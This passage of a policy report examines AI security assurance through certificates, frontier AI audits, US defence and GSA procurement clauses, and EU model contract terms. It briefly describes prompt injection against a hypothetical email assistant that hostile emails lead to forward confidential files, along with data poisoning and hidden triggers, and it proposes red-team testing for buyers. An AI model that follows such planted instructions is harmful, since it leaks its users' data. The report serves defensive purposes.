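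New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, has a similar weakness at an earlier stage. Employers that use automated hiring tools must obtain a bias audit and publish a summary, but each employer largely decides whether the law covers its tool. When Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke the law and how many had no covered tool.

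### The case for certificates

Certificates still have some value. An organisation preparing for ISO/IEC 42001 has to list its AI systems, put a named person in charge of each risk and review them every year, which many companies would not otherwise do. A management system can also stay useful as attacks change, because it requires the company to reassess its risks, whereas a clause that demands a particular filter becomes outdated.

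Certificates also save effort. Without them, a supplier with 300 customers might face 300 different questionnaires, and a small buyer has no staff to judge the answers. An accredited certifier at least sends an outsider to inspect the supplier. A supplier also takes a larger risk by lying to a certifier than by exaggerating on its own website.

There is no evidence yet that AI certificates reduce successful attacks, and the schemes are too new to expect any. Such evidence might resemble the insurance data behind Cyber Essentials, including its selection bias. AIUC and its partners are well placed to do better, since they could compare insurance claims with test results for the same agents and publish both.

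For now, a certificate is most useful to a buyer as a reason to ask for other evidence. If a developer holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification, test records should exist, so the buyer can reasonably ask for them and learn something from a refusal.

### Stronger audits of AI developers

The most detailed proposal for going further is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which concerns the few companies that build the most capable models. It argues that publishing more information won't be enough, because many security details should stay secret and need expert interpretation. Auditors would instead get access to staff and to non-public material such as model internals and training records. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses internally and never releases.

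The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and take less on trust. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

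Buyers could easily misread these levels, as they misread the Orange Book's classes. A level describes how much confidence the audit deserves, so a company whose Level 2 audit found serious failings could still truthfully advertise that it was "audited to Level 2". Publishing the audit's conclusion next to the level would help.

Several of the paper's recommendations address problems that have recurred since the 1980s. Findings would state their assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold, so a report on a model would lapse when the developer replaced that model. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between the industry and audit firms. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but does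 not settle on one.

The Delve affair made the question of who checks the auditors pressing. The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron to inspect the accountants of listed companies. The new non-profit body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The PCAOB's record is encouraging. It inspects actual audits and publishes how often firms lacked enough evidence for their opinions, and its 2025 inspections found far fewer such cases than its 2024 inspections, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for SOC 2.

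People who would benefit from more auditing helped to write the proposals for it. Two contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work at AIUC, and the paper recommends that governments clarify how insurance covers AI and require the frontier companies they buy from to carry specific cover. *AI Security Priorities* ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among its priorities for importance, and specifications for expert red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. These rankings reflect the informed opinion of more than 20 leaders and experts, gathered through interviews and a workshop. Three of the paper's contributors, including two founders, work at Irregular, which sells red-teaming and auditing. The paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market, and RAND's peer reviewers received the disclosure and had to check the method for bias. The disclosure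 helps readers allow for the conflict of interest, and most of the accountants' brochures contain no such statement.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing, with the strictest ones for fields such as health and defence. Few other customers could insist on this kind of access. The proposal would have little effect on M's developer, which is too small to be covered, unless the large model companies passed their audit results to the firms that build products on their models.

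## AI security in US government contracts, 2016–2026

The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, is one of the few customers large enough to make its suppliers accept an audit. It had been trying to enforce ordinary computer security through its contracts for about nine years when Congress told it to do the same for AI.

### A score for 110 requirements

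In October 2016 the Department of Defense finalised DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause for suppliers that handle sensitive but unclassified military information. The clause requires them to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST's SP 800-171 and to report a cyber incident within 72 hours. NIST derived most of the security requirements from SP 800-53, and they bind a private company only when a contract includes them. Suppliers must also pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle the same information.

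Suppliers had until the end of 2017 to comply, and the Department seldom checked whether they had. A company in effect vouched for its own security by signing the contract. In 2019 the Department's inspector general found that a small sample of contractors did not consistently fix known flaws or require a second proof of identity at login. The sample was not random, so it doesn't show how common these failures were.

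From late 2020, the Department also required companies to have a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so a company that meets none scores −203. Most companies calculated their own scores and entered them in a government database.

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it the correct score was −142. The company had lost 252 of the 313 available points but had reported losing six. It corrected the score in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. A whistleblower can start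 such a case and keep part of the money.

The case was fairly easy to build because the Department had assigned points to each numbered requirement, so two competent people scoring the same network should have reached similar totals. The contract clause also requires "adequate security", but prosecutors would have had much more trouble with a case based on those words alone.

A fixed list also becomes outdated. NIST replaced Revision 2 of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but the Department of War (2026) confirmed in a July memo to its contracting officers that contractors still have to follow it. Revision 2 requires a minimum level of password complexity, although NIST's guidelines for government logins now forbid composition rules, such as requiring a mix of character types.

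### The certification scheme and its suspension

The Department of Defense announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in early 2020 because it could not rely on contractors to grade themselves. Level 1 covers basic safeguards, which companies assess themselves. Level 2 adds no safeguards beyond the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, which contracts already demanded, but for many contracts a company must hire an approved outside assessor to check them. At Level 3, for the most sensitive work, government staff do the assessment.

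The first phase, which began on 10 November 2025, required self-assessments. The second would have made outside assessment a condition of winning many contracts from November 2026. According to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*, the Department had estimated that this would affect about 76,000 businesses and cost each $104,670 to $117,768. One round of assessments would therefore have cost roughly $8–9 billion.

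On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification requirements. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) that the costs were prohibitive for small businesses and that there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline. Officials also told contracting officers to remove the outside assessment requirement from solicitations, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Self-assessments are still required, and the government still inspects some companies itself.

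The Department then asked contractors for their views. Davies said that it received over 1,100 responses and that more than half supported the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). That is a modest majority, given that the respondents were largely companies that would have paid for the assessments. The assessors, who also had a financial interest, asked how the Department would now prove that its suppliers followed the rules.

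Davies also argued that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment records a company's state on one day while attacks keep changing. She wanted continuous checks, and pointed out that CMMC didn't cover protecting a factory's production line. Both criticisms are fair, and the payment card industry had already learned the first from the Heartland breach. But until the Department has a replacement, it mostly relies on self-assessment, which is also done at one point in time and isn't independent.

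Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors doubted their self-assessments even as the scores reached a record high. Kovacs (2026) reported similar findings from Kiteworks and CyberSheath surveys in *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*. Both companies sell help with compliance and benefit when contractors worry, but the MORSECORP case suggests that the worry is reasonable.

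In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the Department who led CMMC in its early years, argued against loosening the standard. The reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### Section 1513

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, became law on 18 December 2025. It orders the Department of Defense to develop a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it buys. As far as feasible, the framework must extend existing schemes such as CMMC and draw on NIST's SP 800 publications. The Department must then change its purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow the framework.

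The law covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Department. It protects the finished system as well as source code, model parameters, training data and the software used to evaluate a model. The strictest requirements are for the most capable systems, which foreign intelligence services are most likely to want. These requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems.

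Section 1513, which is addressed to the Department's suppliers, lists data poisoning, adversarial tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data. It does not define them or mention the conditions under which researchers demonstrated them. The list is not exhaustive, and it omits prompt injection. Section 1512, which governs the Department's own use of AI, includes the closest attack, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

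The law lists data poisoning under supply-chain risks, next to counterfeit parts. This grouping makes sense for a tampered model that a contractor downloads from someone else. But it could mislead a drafter, because an assessor looking for counterfeit parts asks for a list of suppliers, and that list would not include an attacker who poisons a training dataset through an expired web domain.

Extending CMMC to AI products would be harder, because a CMMC assessor examines whether a company's network protects the government's information. M, the email assistant, could still forward files from a well-protected network. None of the 110 requirements in SP 800-171 calls for a test such as sending M 100 hostile emails. The Department would have to add tests of the product itself, which current assessors were not trained to run. SP 800-53 overlays for AI could supply some of the missing controls,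 but NIST has not finished any.

The law also directs the Department to weigh the benefits of each requirement against any resulting slowdown in AI development. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the law sets no deadline for the framework itself. The only fixed date was for a progress update to Congress, due within 180 days, by 16 June 2026.

That deadline passed, as the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* pointed out. The Department does not appear to have published an update or a draft of the framework by December 2026, though it may have briefed the committees privately. Twenty-seven days after the deadline, the Department suspended the second phase of CMMC, and it can hardly finish an extension to the scheme while it is redesigning the scheme itself.

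### Three texts of the GSA clause

Civilian agencies took a different approach. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, replacing a Biden-era memo on buying AI. It told agencies to favour American AI and to stop suppliers from training publicly available models on the government's non-public data without consent. A second memorandum, in December 2025, carried out a presidential order against "ideological biases" in models that agencies buy. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) traces the first draft of the General Services Administration's AI clause, numbered 552.239-7001, to M-25-22 and earlier policies.

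GSA published that draft in March 2026 and a much-revised version in June. The final text is in a GSA memo, RGO-2026-01, and took effect on 19 October 2026. It is a "class deviation", which lets GSA use the clause without waiting for formal rulemaking, until GSA withdraws or formally adopts it.

| | March 2026 | June 2026 | In force from 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the clause | "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems" | "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems" | Government data within large language model systems |
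| Scope | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | A language model that processes government data, unless its use is incidental or it is part of a common commercial product | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data; contractors' internal use is exempt |
| Flowdown | The contractor answers for every company that provides the AI | Separate clauses for four roles, such as developer and operator | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
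| 72-hour notice | A confirmed or suspected security incident | A security incident | A material violation of the clause |
| Effort in overseeing suppliers | Full responsibility for their compliance | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" |
| Government's right to test | Automated tests at any time, with benchmarks it may keep secret | Must disclose enough to explain a finding of non-compliance | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses |
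| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | The same | At any time |
| Foreign and open models | Only American AI, with no foreign components | Use American-controlled models as much as possible; minor foreign components allowed | Foreign-control terms need not reach fully open models or open-source components, but do reach models that publish only their parameters |

The March and October versions both give the contractor seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful or more biased. The final text refers to a "material change that materially increases" bias, so a supplier could argue either that the change was not material or that the increase in bias was not.

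### What the comments changed

The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, warned in its comments on the first draft that burdensome terms would drive companies away and leave the government "less, not more, secure". GSA's second draft was much gentler. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it dropped the ban on foreign components, protected trade secrets, and required GSA to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix the fault before ending the contract and charging the contractor for removing the system.

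More than 75 comments followed. The main dispute was over who should be responsible for a model that one company publishes and another installs. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Nvidia objected that the June text put duties on publishers of open models who might never see any government data. Palantir objected to being held responsible for models it did not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Each company had a commercial reason to place the duty elsewhere, but both had a point, because the publisher can't log an agency's files and the installer can't examine how the publisher trained the model.

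GSA kept the rule and accepted Nvidia's principle that "obligations should follow the data". The final clause binds a subcontractor only if it handles government data, and the prime contractor remains responsible for the rest. The trade association PSC (2026) had said the earlier flowdown was unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters are public but whose training data and code are not. GSA gave the industry less than it wanted, since only fully open models and open-source components are exempt from the foreign-control terms. Most well-known open models are open-weight, so the terms still cover them.

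One security argument for that line is that outsiders can search a fully open model's training data for poison, while an open-weight model gives them only the finished parameters. In June, GSA had asked commenters whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign control, where changes to a model "could covertly affect" government data or decisions. A hidden trigger would be such a change. But the owner's nationality is only indirect evidence of whether a model contains a trigger, because an American developer who collects text from the public web can pick up a few hundred planted documents as easily as anyone else.

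The comments also led to the removal of most of the language on "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer accurately and admit uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, was less relieved because the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", a term nobody has defined.

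### Safeguarding data or withstanding attacks

GSA's March draft, despite its title, does not mention prompt injection, data poisoning or adversarial testing. It asks for documents on testing methods only once, for tests of compliance with the unbiased AI principles. Most of its "safeguarding" provisions cover who owns government data, where contractors may store it, who may read it and when contractors must delete it.

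The June title made that narrower meaning explicit. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the final clause's main provisions on testing, suspension and notice. Neither those provisions nor the rest of the article mentions any of the three attacks, and the nearest terms are "safety" and "safety guardrails". A contractor reading the provisions would learn that the government cares about guardrails, but not which attacker those guardrails have to withstand.

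The clause can still apply to an attack that it does not name. The March draft required reasonable safeguards against unauthorised disclosure, including disclosure caused by "human or machine error". If an agency installed M and a stranger's email made it forward a confidential file, the contractor could hardly argue that those words did not cover the disclosure.

Contract rules that protect data leave two gaps. Unless someone tests the system first, they catch a failure only after the data has been taken. The second gap is attacks that take no data. An attacker can change the government's decisions by getting a model to rank one bid above the others, or by poisoning the model before the government buys it. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers changes to a system's outputs for this reason. A clause that mainly protects data covers them only through its general terms on accuracy and guardrails.

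### What a contracting officer could check

A contracting officer could confirm that the contractor's flowdowns, attestations and diligence records are all in the file without learning whether M follows instructions from unauthorized parties. The right to run automated tests is more useful if the agency has the technical staff to run them.

1. Before the award, ask for the supplier's own attack results and the conditions of each test.
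2. Write a private set of several hundred emails with hidden instructions and run them against M as the agency has configured it, with dummy files in place of real ones.
3. Run the same set again whenever the supplier gives notice of a material change, and at intervals in case it does not.
4. Replace some of the emails each time, because a supplier that sees the old ones can block them without fixing anything else.

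The third step needs more emails than an officer might expect. Suppose M forwards a file 40 times in 100 before an update and 50 times in 100 after it. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is √(0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100), or about 7 percentage points. The 10-point increase is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. With 500 emails each time, the standard error falls to about 3.1 points, and the same increase would be more than three standard errors, which is strong evidence that the update made M worse.

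The March draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret, which helps stop suppliers from training on the test. But a supplier that learns only that it failed can't fix the fault or dispute the result. Under the June draft's compromise, officials explain an adverse finding in confidence, and this approach seems right for attack tests too.

The word "automated" is also a limitation, because a fixed set of emails does not replace a human red team. The final clause's open-ended list of "other factors" lets the government choose what it measures, but whether the government could use human testers is less clear. An agency that wants human testers should say so in its own order.

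A dishonest attestation could also lead to a False Claims Act case, as MORSECORP's score did. But prosecutors would have to prove the statement false, and "we used best efforts to vet our subcontractors" is much harder to disprove than a score of 104. If a supplier certified that hidden instructions had succeeded in at most five of 500 tries in a test using a stated method, someone could check the claim by rerunning the test.

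### Europe's model clauses

Public buyers in the EU can use the model contractual clauses for AI, which grew out of terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018. A group of procurement specialists updated them in March 2025 with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The clauses are voluntary, and a buyer has to attach them to its own contract.

The full version makes the AI Act's duties contractual promises to the buyer, including measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples. It therefore names attacks that the American clause omits, but it is as vague as the Act about how strong the measures must be. The parties can specify the details for a particular system in annexes, though a town council with no specialist will probably write little in them. The clauses also let the buyer audit the supplier. For the hiring tool that followed ten of 100 hidden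 instructions, a private employer could borrow the wording and add its own limit, which would help with a tool sold before the Act's duties begin.

Contracting officers must use GSA's clause where it applies. This is an advantage over a voluntary European clause, which, even with better wording, offers no protection if the buyer does not know it exists.

### Whether purchasing power is a good instrument

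Supporters expect government contracts to change products for everyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied for the AI provisions, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that procurement requirements give vendors a market incentive to design for security and protect against model theft and poisoning. In a January alert on section 1513, Crowell & Moring likewise expected the Pentagon's terms to help set de facto standards outside defence. Contract requirements can also take effect faster than laws. GSA went from its first draft to a binding clause in about seven months, whereas the EU's high-risk duties will begin more than six years after the Commission proposed them.

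The Orange Book is the best evidence against this, because the government was too small a market to change how vendors built operating systems. Government is also a small part of the market for language models, so a company that dislikes the terms can sell to banks and hospitals instead. The firms most able to leave may be the ones the government most wants. The warnings came from companies that wanted lighter terms, and none of the comments reported so far includes a count of suppliers that left.

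Cost is a stronger objection for small firms. A $105,000 assessment is negligible for a large defence contractor but could be a year's profit for a machine shop with 20 staff. According to Pillsbury, Congress was considering a $50 million grant programme to help smaller contractors when the Department suspended the second phase. Even if spent entirely on assessments, that money would have paid for fewer than 480 of the 76,000.

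Agencies can also withdraw requirements as quickly as they impose them. The Department spent six years preparing outside assessments, and two memos stopped them in a day, after some companies had already paid to get ready. Companies that expect the next official to reverse a rule have less reason to invest in meeting it. GSA's clause faces the same risk until formal rulemaking is complete. Purchasing terms can also include policies other than security. The first drafts covered ideological neutrality in more detail than how a model should behave when a stranger tries to control it.

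Procurement requirements have worked best when the buyer could measure compliance and someone faced a penalty for lying about it. SP 800-171 met both conditions once the Department had a scoring method, although the scores were often wrong. GSA has promised another public comment period before it makes the AI clause permanent. Adding a required report of attack results to the existing seven-day notice requirement would be a small change.
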